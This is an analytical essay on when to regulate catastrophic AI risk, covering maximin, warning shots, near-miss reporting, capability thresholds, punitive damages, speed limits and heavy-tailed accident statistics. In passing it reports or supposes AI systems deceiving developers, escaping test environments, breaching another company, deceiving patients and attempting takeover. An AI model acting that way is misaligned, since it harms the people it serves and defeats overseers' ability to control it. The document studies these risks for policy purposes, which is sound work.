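The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, with two options. The first yields either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* quotes this example but points out that the first option could be better if the chance of being shot were tiny. It also cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense under three conditions: people cannot assign probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the outcomes they reject are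 intolerable. AI may well meet the first and third conditions. It meets the second only if people care little about new medicines and higher incomes.

Maximin can also forbid almost anything, because almost anything has a terrible worst case. In a pandemic, it might require everyone to stay at home indefinitely. It may not even favour regulation. Suppose a future plague would kill everyone unless a very capable AI designed a vaccine in time. Then the worst case with regulation is also extinction, so maximin favours neither policy. Gardiner's remedy is to consider only realistic threats. This is sensible, but deciding which threats are realistic requires some judgment about probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

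Tokson argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the chances that people build superhuman AI, that it pursues the wrong goals, and that it then destroys humanity. He cites survey estimates of 10 percent or more. If the risk is anywhere near 10 percent, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a great deal of precaution without maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Maximin would require the same precaution even if the risk were one in a trillion, and few people would agree to that.

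Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis for this reason. People who say they can't put a number on a risk still decide whether to cross the road, and officials also have to make decisions about such risks. He wants agencies to include heavy tails in their calculations and to explain their reasoning in words wherever a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. A better estimate can then change the decision, which avoids the main fault in maximin.

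### Why a slower rollout might pay

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a cautious conclusion without using maximin or assuming an infinite loss. The planner in their model is risk-neutral. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, in which case a disaster arrives at a random time and each sector using the technology may be unable to give it up. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

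A sector should switch once

gain this year > μ × λ × p × L

where μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, p the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L the total future loss if it can't. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and p is a half. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident, so μ falls to about 8 percent after twenty quiet years and 3 percent after forty.

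In the example, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement slows adoption because greater capability also means greater damage, and when the future benefits are very large, a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them.

The formula also implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case, or 9 in the faster one. This is partly because of risk, and partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start equally good, so a sector that switches early gains almost nothing. An AI system that was already much better than what it replaced would justify earlier adoption.

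Waiting is attractive in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that people learn just as fast when nobody uses the technology, so delay provides the same information with less exposure. Gans disputes this assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman say they make it mostly for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption might help people learn. If neither testing nor ordinary use would reveal a danger, years without accidents should not reassure anyone, and both their model and Gans's are too optimistic.

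### A failure that comes without warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the worst AI danger would come without smaller accidents first. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that a system able to kill everyone could also avoid the clumsy mistakes that would give people a chance to stop it. They also argue that the harm would not build up gradually, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

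Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist tricks an AI model into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that the trick worked only because the model was not capable enough to detect it, so the next one should be more capable. Either response would speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

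They also doubt that engineers could find the cause. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable fault in silver-plated wire near a leaky cooling line. The pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA changed the design and went on to succeed in six of seven attempts to land on the moon. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually trains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the specific fault that caused it.

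The argument makes two claims. The first is that the decisive failure would come without warning. This depends on whether AI would pass quickly from too weak to do much harm to too strong to stop, and on whether such systems would hide their faults in the meantime. Failed escape attempts would be warnings, and the supplement itself lists attempts to deceive developers and escape from servers in laboratory tests. The second claim is that people would ignore or misread the warnings they got. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as an example. Whether or not a laboratory leak caused it, the pandemic was an obvious occasion to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but most of the world did not ban them.

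That second claim is also a problem for early regulation, because a government that won't act after millions of deaths seems unlikely to act before any. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that preparation matters more than the size of the shock. After the attacks of September 11, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people who have prepared a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to get it adopted, but they don't think anyone should wait for one.

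### What early rules cost

A rule written before any harm may aim at the wrong thing. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that regulation cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. This is right about unforeseeable harms but less convincing about dangers that people have described for years, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, where a developer at least knows what to test for.

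Precaution against one danger can increase another, and Wiener warns that such trade-offs may themselves be catastrophic. A country that closes its nuclear plants for fear of a meltdown and burns coal instead avoids the risk of a rare disaster but suffers steady harm from air pollution. Scholars once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for maximin. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says both examples now look badly out of date.

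Supporters of early regulation often argue that a government can repeal a bad law but cannot undo an extinction. That is a good argument, but repeal may be harder than it sounds, because early rules may protect the companies that are already ahead. If a licence requires $20 million of testing, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a new one with $30 million may give up. The remaining companies then have a reason to defend the rule even after everyone else has decided it was a mistake. Applying the rule only to the largest models would spare most small companies.

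The biggest drawback of regulating before any harm may be that people go without AI's benefits. If AI could speed up the discovery of a treatment by ten years, a ten-year delay would cause deaths, as an accident would, but nobody could tell who had died because of it. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" to reduce this loss. Sectors where AI could do little damage would adopt it freely, while the most dangerous ones would have to wait until a set date. For example, a school could use an AI tutoring system years before a power company could let AI control the grid.

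The sandbox controls where people use AI, so it would not help with an accident during training or testing, before any sector had adopted the system. Preventing that would require rules for the developer's laboratory, as Arbel and colleagues propose. Such rules would also cover research that might never have hurt anyone, and officials would have to choose the precautions without evidence from an accident.

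## The case for triggers that respond to near misses and capabilities

Officials who write rules before any harm occurs have no accidents to learn from, but they can use evidence from near misses and capability tests. Engineers may stop an AI agent just after it breaks out of a test environment, or find in a laboratory test that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Under a pre-harm trigger, either event starts legal duties, so the government can act before anyone dies and still leave most systems alone.

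The company that would bear the new duties usually sees evidence of near misses and capabilities first, and it may be able to keep the trigger from firing without making its systems safer. This would be much easier under some of the four main designs than under others.

### Reporting and investigating near misses

Aviation rules already require investigations of near misses, but the incident rules in AI laws mostly apply only after harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in force. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers incidents that have already caused harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One clause in California's law requires developers to report a model even without harm if it deceives them to get round their controls, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour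 and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for closing such gaps. Kara wants developers to report near misses as well as harm, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. To support these investigations, the law would specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways of telling whose agent did what. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check the fixes, and other companies would learn the lessons. Kara also suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal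 protection to companies that report early and candidly.

Near misses are hard to define, since almost any strange output from a model could have caused harm in some situation. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no threat to national security, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of the claims would then count as an incident. Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no training in cybersecurity find and exploit software flaws. If such a person does so with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if the only computer attacked was the person's own. The agency could then investigate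 the cause and require all relevant developers, not just the one that reported, to improve their safeguards.

Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, although he notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. Several of the escapes in 2026 began in test environments, so Kara's wider scope looks necessary. A developer could also weaken Ortega's trigger by making fewer or vaguer claims, so an agency would need the power to reject a case that commits the developer to too little.

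A fixed list of events is harder to weaken. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event are automatically escalated to the highest level, whether or not anyone has been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a developer losing control of its system. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They think it suits dangers where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the warning and the damage. For example, a developer may notice that its model has helped someone design a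 weapon but never find out what that person did next.

Another criterion groups small incidents that share a cause. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would have been a severe incident, but together they met the test for escalation. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three were discarded. Even rules designed to catch near misses can let a worrying one through. One of the three discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues had included as a near miss involving weapons.

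Companies can also avoid reporting near misses by not monitoring for them closely. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and they cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A company that improves its monitoring will find more near misses and look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't. This is a good reason to offer safe harbours, and to penalise failures to monitor as well as failures to report.

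Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that very broad reporting duties can flood regulators with poor data or lead companies to comply only superficially. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reporting. Kara wants to require much more, but something like Gomez and colleagues' list of three could be a compromise. The theft of a model's weights is a narrow category, and it is serious even if nobody has yet used the weights to hurt anyone.

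### Capability thresholds

Developers can also test what a model can do and act on the result. Under the usual arrangement, an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must stop developing or releasing it until certain safeguards are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can provide expert help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer would have to train the model to refuse such requests and also keep the weights secure, because anyone who had them could undo the training. Developers of models without the capability would not have to pay for these safeguards.

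This design can work even if the worst accidents come without smaller ones first, because a laboratory test, unlike a near-miss report, doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong. But it covers only the dangers somebody thought to test for.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

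In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as keeping what had worked and improving the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's blunter reason, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

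The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated Anthropic's honesty but concluded that the company had basically given up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. People disagree about how much had changed, because some thought Anthropic's promise had always depended on other companies doing the same. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that none of the Anthropic employees they had talked to about the policy had described it that way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. These give outsiders more information, but a risk report does not by itself stop anyone from training a model.

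Anthropic's explanation counts against voluntary promises more than against thresholds. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, it loses customers and a rival builds the dangerous model anyway. A law could make every company in a country pause at the same threshold, though foreign rivals would remain a problem. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators getting involved.

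A legal threshold could still drift. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment somebody might have written in 2020 to pause if an AI system behaves deceptively, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. AI systems have since done all of these things, and development continued, perhaps partly because people learned that the early signs were less dangerous than they had feared. But a threshold will never stop development if people find a reason to move it whenever a model reaches it.

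The easiest way to game a capability threshold is to test badly. A developer that chooses its own test also decides how hard to try to bring out the dangerous capability, and a half-hearted attempt may miss it. Having outside evaluators run the tests would help if they had enough time and access to the model.

### Making companies pay for the catastrophe they risked

Weil's punitive damages need a victim, so they are not strictly a pre-harm trigger, but they do make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In his clinical trial example, every participant receives the same amount. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a more general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

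S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss in cases small enough to compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved such injuries would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harm.

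Suppose a hospital's AI system harms 100 people, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. It deceived 40 of them into risky treatment and made simple billing errors in the other 60 cases. Experts persuade the jury that releasing the system carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. Preventing the deception would have reduced that risk in proportion, so E_P is 1 for those 40 people. Fixing the billing errors would not have reduced it at all, so E_P is 0 for the other 60. The average, E_A, is 0.4. Each deceived patient then receives

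$100 million × (0.1 / 10) × (1 / 0.4) = $2.5 million

in punitive damages. Together the 40 receive $100 million, exactly the expected cost of the catastrophe, while the people with the wrong bills receive only compensation.

A jury would have great trouble estimating N. Weil suggests using capability tests to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system could take it and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up these estimates gives a lower limit, because nobody will have thought of every route. The jury should ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it released the system, without knowing about the accident. Weil isn't very worried about errors by individual juries, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. Regulators also have to estimate the risk, and they must do so before any failure has provided evidence about the system.

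The scheme also has a limit on the size of the catastrophe. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe with harm H, q the chance of a smaller accident that leads to punitive damages, and W the most that the company and its insurers can pay. To cover the risk, the damages after a small accident must come to pH/q. The company can pay this only if

H ≤ (q/p) × W

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil writes that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only ten times that maximum if there are ten. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he puts the largest current insurance policies at around $10 billion, which makes the two limits $10 trillion and $100 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, those limits equal a million deaths and 10,000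 deaths. Charging fully for human extinction would take about eight million warning shots per extinction, even without counting future generations. A higher insurable maximum would help, but not nearly enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could cover all or most of about $20 billion, which would only halve the number of warning shots needed.

American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the plaintiff's actual loss. Shavell and a co-author argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, but courts did not follow them. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute would also let companies know what to expect before the first accident, which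 courts cannot do.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that small harms connected to catastrophe might be hard to find, and that damages for them would be too noisy a signal to make companies more careful. It proposes that the government insure catastrophic risks itself, charge AI companies for the cover and spend the money on safety research. Companies would then pay even if no accident happened, but to set the price, officials would need much the same estimate of N as Weil's jury. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that limiting or barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure. Weil wants both compulsory insurance and more punitive damages, so his two remedies may conflict.

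### A limit on how fast a technology can grow

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow people to learn about a technology both by using it, as Gans assumes, and by waiting, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Their rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. The company faces an infinite penalty if it exceeds the cap and none otherwise. The cap is always in force, so no single event has to trigger it. As the regulator learns more, it decides how much further the cap may rise. Bad news can stop the cap from rising but cannot lower it, because the model assumes that nobody can undo past growth.

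The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology if it controlled everything itself and knew only what it knows now. The company may know much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the company learns privately, society does at least as well on average under this cap as it would if the regulator were in direct control. No other rule in their model, including taxes that vary with scale and time, can guarantee a better outcome.

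This works because a company that slows down voluntarily has a reason society would share. Suppose a technology would bring society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, while the company would gain 10 or lose only 5. If the choice is made once, with no chance to learn more, society should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 9 percent, but the company would go ahead at anything up to 67 percent. The cap prevents the company from going faster than the regulator would. If the company stays below the cap because of something it has learned privately, that information must be bad enough to deter even a company that bears little of the loss, so society is better off letting it slow down.

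The paper's second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its rule. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better rule partway through. Anthropic's promise to pause lacked this property, because Anthropic wanted to drop it once its competitors were moving fast.

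The theorems assume that the technology is either good or bad, that scaling up is irreversible, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume that, compared with society, the company either feels less of the harm or captures more of the gains. This last assumption fits many AI companies, but it excludes a company that is more afraid of an accident than society is. The model has only one company, so it leaves out races between rivals. The average in "at least as well on average" is calculated using the regulator's own beliefs. If there is no sign of a danger until the technology reaches a very large scale, the regulator will grow more confident and let the cap rise towards that scale.

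Koh and Sanguanmoo make modest claims for the rule in practice. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training looks premature in hindsight, and they leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. But they show that the result still holds if slower growth also gives people time to develop safeguards. The obvious way to game a speed limit is to grow in a direction it doesn't measure. For instance, a cap on the number of users would not stop a company from training a far more capable model for its own staff.

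### Removing the warnings but not the danger

All of these rules give companies a reason to avoid whatever triggers or tightens them. A developer could train a model until it stopped misbehaving in the ways that engineers notice, without removing the cause. The developer would then have fewer near misses to report, better test results, and fewer lawsuits. The regulator, seeing less evidence of danger, might also let a speed limit rise, even though a rare, very large accident could be as likely as before.

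Weil accepts this objection. In the AXRP interview he says he is worried that companies might "iron out" all the cases small enough to compensate without solving the catastrophic risk. His main answer is the formula, under which a company that removes only the small harms pays no less in punitive damages. Suppose the hospital's developer halves the number of deceived patients to 20 with a superficial fix that leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Those 20 share the same $100 million, so each receives $5 million instead of $2.5 million. The developer saves on ordinary compensation, but its punitive damages fall only if it reduces N.

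This is a good reply to partial fixes. Weil notes one exception, a developer that eliminates compensable harm, and the limit on what a developer can pay widens that exception. If the developer makes deception so rare that the chance of any victim is only one in 200, the punitive damages after such a case would have to be $20 billion to keep the expected payment at $100 million. If the developer and its insurers can pay only $10 billion, the expected payment falls to $50 million, although the catastrophic risk is unchanged. In this example, gaming starts to save the developer money once the chance of a warning shot falls below 1 percent.

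Weil also doubts that companies could remove the warnings so thoroughly. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, suggested that a very capable AI system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that a system might try to take over and fail, or might care so much about one narrow task that it didn't mind getting caught. Even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one might, and a developer could not be sure beforehand which kind it had. He says he doesn't know how common warning shots will be, or whether some kinds of failure have none.

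Weil proposes to address that possibility with compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that expected no small accidents would still have to persuade an insurer to cover the system before training or releasing it, and the insurer could ask for evidence that the underlying problem was gone. If there were strong reasons to think that warning shots were rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs.

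## What a heavy tail implies about warnings and losses

How often warning shots occur depends partly on how AI accidents vary in size. Small accidents outnumber large ones even when the distribution has a heavy tail, so a heavy tail doesn't by itself make warning shots rare. The accident that sets off a harm trigger will usually be far short of a catastrophe. But it may be enormous, and that possibility can account for most of the expected harm even when it is quite unlikely.

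Suppose that new rules begin after the first AI accident that kills more than 50 people (T = 50), which is close to the casualty figure in California's law. Call an accident that kills more than 50,000 a catastrophe (C = 50,000). Assume that no accident can kill more than 5 million (M = 5 million) and that accident sizes above T follow a Pareto distribution, a power law with tail exponent α. The numbers are made up, but the results depend mainly on α and on the ratios between T, C and M.

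### The accident that fires the trigger

If there were no cap, the chance that an accident above T is also above C would be (T/C)^α. With a cap, the tail has to stop at M. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, give the formula for this case:

P(X > C) = [(C/T)^(−α) − (M/T)^(−α)] / [1 − (M/T)^(−α)]

Here C/T is 1,000 and M/T is 100,000. With α = 0.5, the numerator is 0.0316 − 0.0032 and the denominator is 0.9968, so the chance is 2.9 percent.

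| | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first event above T is a catastrophe | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Smaller events above T for each catastrophe | 1 million | 1,000 | 34 |
| Median deaths in the first event | 71 | 100 | 199 |
| Mean deaths in the first event | 100 | 576 | 15,800 |
| Share of all deaths that occur in catastrophes | 0.1% | 40% | 90% |

Even at α = 0.5, a very heavy tail, the first event is a smaller accident 97% of the time. Heavy tails therefore don't rule out warnings. A society that could learn all it needed from one accident and act on it the same day would avoid nearly all of its catastrophes.

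However, the average cost of that first lesson rises steeply as the tail gets heavier. At α = 0.5 half of all first events kill fewer than 200 people, and a legislator who imagines a typical one will imagine something of that size. The mean is about 80 times larger, because a few of these accidents kill hundreds of thousands or millions. (The mean is easy to check in this case, since at α = 0.5 it is the square root of T × M.)

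With a thin tail, the size of the threshold tells people roughly what to expect. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes this comparison for the bell curve, where an observation more than four standard deviations from the average will typically be only slightly more than four away. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that for power laws there is no such thing as a typical large deviation. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains why: a power law has the same shape at every scale. At α = 2 and with no cap, accidents above 50 deaths kill 100 people on average, and accidents above 5,000 deaths kill 10,000. (Newman's exponents are one higher than the α used here, because he measures the density of the distribution, so his 2.5 is 1.5 here.)

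The cap, M, barely changes the chance of a catastrophe but can greatly change the mean. If the worst accident could kill all 8 billion people, the chance that the first event is a catastrophe would rise only from 2.9 to 3.2 percent at α = 0.5, while the mean would rise from 15,800 deaths to about 632,000. At α = 2, the mean would stay at 100. Much of the answer depends on M, and nobody has a good way to choose it. Weitzman had the same difficulty with his floor under consumption.

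Even people who agree on the cap, M, can disagree about how the tail ends. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, compare three methods. The first cuts the tail off at the cap and rescales the rest, as the table does. The second counts every larger event as equal to the cap. The third, which they prefer, bends the tail smoothly as it approaches the cap. At α = 0.5, the heaviest tail in the table, the mean first event is 15,800, 31,600 and 28,000 deaths respectively, so the table's figure is the lowest of three defensible ones. At α = 1 the choice hardly matters, and the means are 576, 626 and 597.

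### What can happen before the rule works

A new rule does not reduce risk on the day of the accident that prompts it. Suppose two events above T happen each year, independently of one another, and the response lag is three years. On average there will be six more such events before the rule has any effect. If p is the chance that one event is a catastrophe and N is the expected number of further events during the lag, the chance of at least one catastrophe before the rule works is

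1 − (1 − p) × e^(−pN)

The factor (1 − p) is the chance that the first event isn't a catastrophe, and e^(−pN) is the chance that no later event is. With N = 6, the result is 0.7 percent at α = 1 and 18 percent at α = 0.5. The expected death toll over the whole period, including the first event, is about 4,000 at α = 1 and 110,000 at α = 0.5.

Three years may be optimistic. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, an audit of the US agency that regulates workplace safety, found that the agency took between 15 months and 19 years to issue a standard from 1981 to 2010. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee puts the average at seven years and nine months, and more than a quarter of the rules took over ten years. According to the same testimony, the agency had still not issued a rule on explosive dust nearly six years after the US Chemical Safety Board recommended one. Two years after the recommendation,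 sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, a series of iron dust explosions killed five more.

The rate of accidents may also rise during the lag, as more people use AI for more things. If it starts at two a year and grows smoothly, doubling every year, N is about 20 instead of 6. Reported incidents have grown more slowly than that. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. This is only a rough check on the assumption of doubling, because most of these incidents were far too small to set off a trigger at 50 deaths, and some of the increase may come from better reporting.

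| Chance of a catastrophe before the rule works | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| One-year lag, steady rate | 0.3% | 8% |
| Three-year lag, steady rate | 0.7% | 18% |
| Three-year lag, rate grows 55% a year | 1.3% | 32% |
| Three-year lag, rate doubles every year | 2% | 45% |
| Lag of seven years and nine months, steady rate | 1.6% | 38% |

Lowering a harm trigger's threshold helps less than one would expect. Suppose the rule fires at 5 deaths instead of 50, α is 0.5, and the power law holds down to that size. The first event is then a catastrophe only 0.9 percent of the time. But catastrophes during the three-year lag are as frequent as before, because the threshold doesn't affect how often they happen. The total chance of a catastrophe, either as the first event or during the lag, therefore falls only from 18 percent to about 16.5 percent. Keeping the threshold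 at 50 and cutting the lag to one year reduces that total to 8 percent.

So for a harm trigger under a heavy tail, a bill that officials have already drafted may be more useful than a sensitive threshold. The 1938 drug law had a short lag because the bill was already before Congress when the poisonings happened. The calculation slightly understates the value of harm triggers because it assumes that nobody does anything until the rule takes effect. Companies might withdraw a dangerous product within days of an accident, and fear of liability might make them careful in the meantime. The calculation also overstates the value of harm triggers by assuming that the rule works perfectly once it takes effect.

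### Catastrophes with causes of their own

In the calculations so far, small accidents and catastrophes come from the same process, so a rule that prevents one kind prevents the other. If catastrophes come from a separate process, the rule can be triggered on time and still not prevent them.

The physicist Didier Sornette calls such events "dragon-kings". *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) argues that they coexist with power laws in many systems, including financial markets and materials under stress, and come from mechanisms that the smaller events do not reveal. *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes one way this can happen. When the parts of a system are loosely connected, its failures come in all sizes and follow a power law. As the connections get stronger, the parts may begin to act in step, and the whole system can then fail at once. For example, a hundred banks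 that own different assets will fail one or two at a time, but if they all buy the same asset, they may fail together.

The evidence for dragon-kings is mixed. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that they need an additional amplifying mechanism, which may not always be present, and that they are hard to tell apart from ordinary large events. Researchers still dispute whether any earthquakes are dragon-kings. For AI, the idea is plausible but untested. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses mathematically how an AI system close to a tipping point could jump suddenly to an extreme outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares make the clearest claim of a separate mode. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that any AI disaster people survived would come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence.

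Suppose a separate mode causes catastrophes at an average rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If the response to smaller accidents leaves its causes untouched, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in 20 years is

1 − e^(−0.02 × 20) = 33 percent

If the response does reach those causes, the risk is much lower. On average the first trigger event comes after half a year, and the lag adds three more, so the full rate applies for about 3.5 years. Suppose the new rule then removes 90 percent of the hazard. The remaining 16.5 years have a rate of 0.002, and the chance over the whole 20 years is

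1 − e^(−(0.02 × 3.5 + 0.002 × 16.5)) = 10 percent

About two-thirds of that risk comes from the years before the rule takes effect, so even a perfect rule would leave a risk of nearly 7 percent. With the American workplace agency's average lag, a rule that removes 90 percent of the hazard would leave a risk of 17 percent.

The difference between 33 and 10 percent depends on what the response targets. *Policy Shock*, a book about regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that responses vary from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice kills 60 people, and the government responds by requiring doctors to check such advice. That rule would reduce deaths from medical advice, but it would do nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A rule that made developers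 monitor all their systems more closely might help with both.

A separate mode of this size matters most when the ordinary tail is fairly light. At α = 1, ordinary accidents would produce a catastrophe about once in 500 years, so the separate mode would cause nine out of ten catastrophes. At α = 0.5, ordinary accidents would produce one about every 17 or 18 years, and the separate mode would cause about a quarter of all catastrophes. Heavy tails and separate modes are therefore somewhat different reasons to distrust harm triggers. People worried about heavy tails should want a faster response, while people worried about separate modes should want evidence about mechanisms that accidents don't reveal, such as capability tests.

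Experience will not quickly show whether the separate mode exists. If it causes catastrophes at a rate of 0.02 a year, there is an 82 percent chance of seeing none in ten years. A regulator would see about 20 smaller events in that time and might feel well informed about AI accidents. Even 20 years without a catastrophe from this mode would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 0.15 a year, more than seven times the assumed rate.

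### How much of the harm a company would pay for

Liability is supposed to make companies careful before the first accident, which would make the response lag less important. Heavy tails weaken this incentive because a company cannot pay more than it owns. How much this matters depends on the share of expected harm that lies beyond that limit.

Suppose that an AI accident causes a loss of between $1 billion and $10 trillion, that α is 0.5, and that a company has assets of $100 billion. Albrecher and Beirlant give the formula that insurers use for a policy with an upper limit, and it works equally well for a company that can go bankrupt. Let S(x) be the chance that the loss exceeds x, with the cap taken into account. The expected payment is the area under S(x) from zero up to the company's assets, because the company pays each successive dollar only if the loss gets that far. In billions of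 dollars,

expected payment = 1 + ∫₁¹⁰⁰ S(x) dx = 18.2

The average loss is $100 billion, so the company expects to pay about 18 percent of the harm. It can still fully compensate the victims of ten out of every eleven accidents, so the system might appear to work even though 82 percent of the expected harm would go unpaid. With the same limits, the company would pay 61 percent of the harm if α = 1 and 99.5 percent if α = 2.

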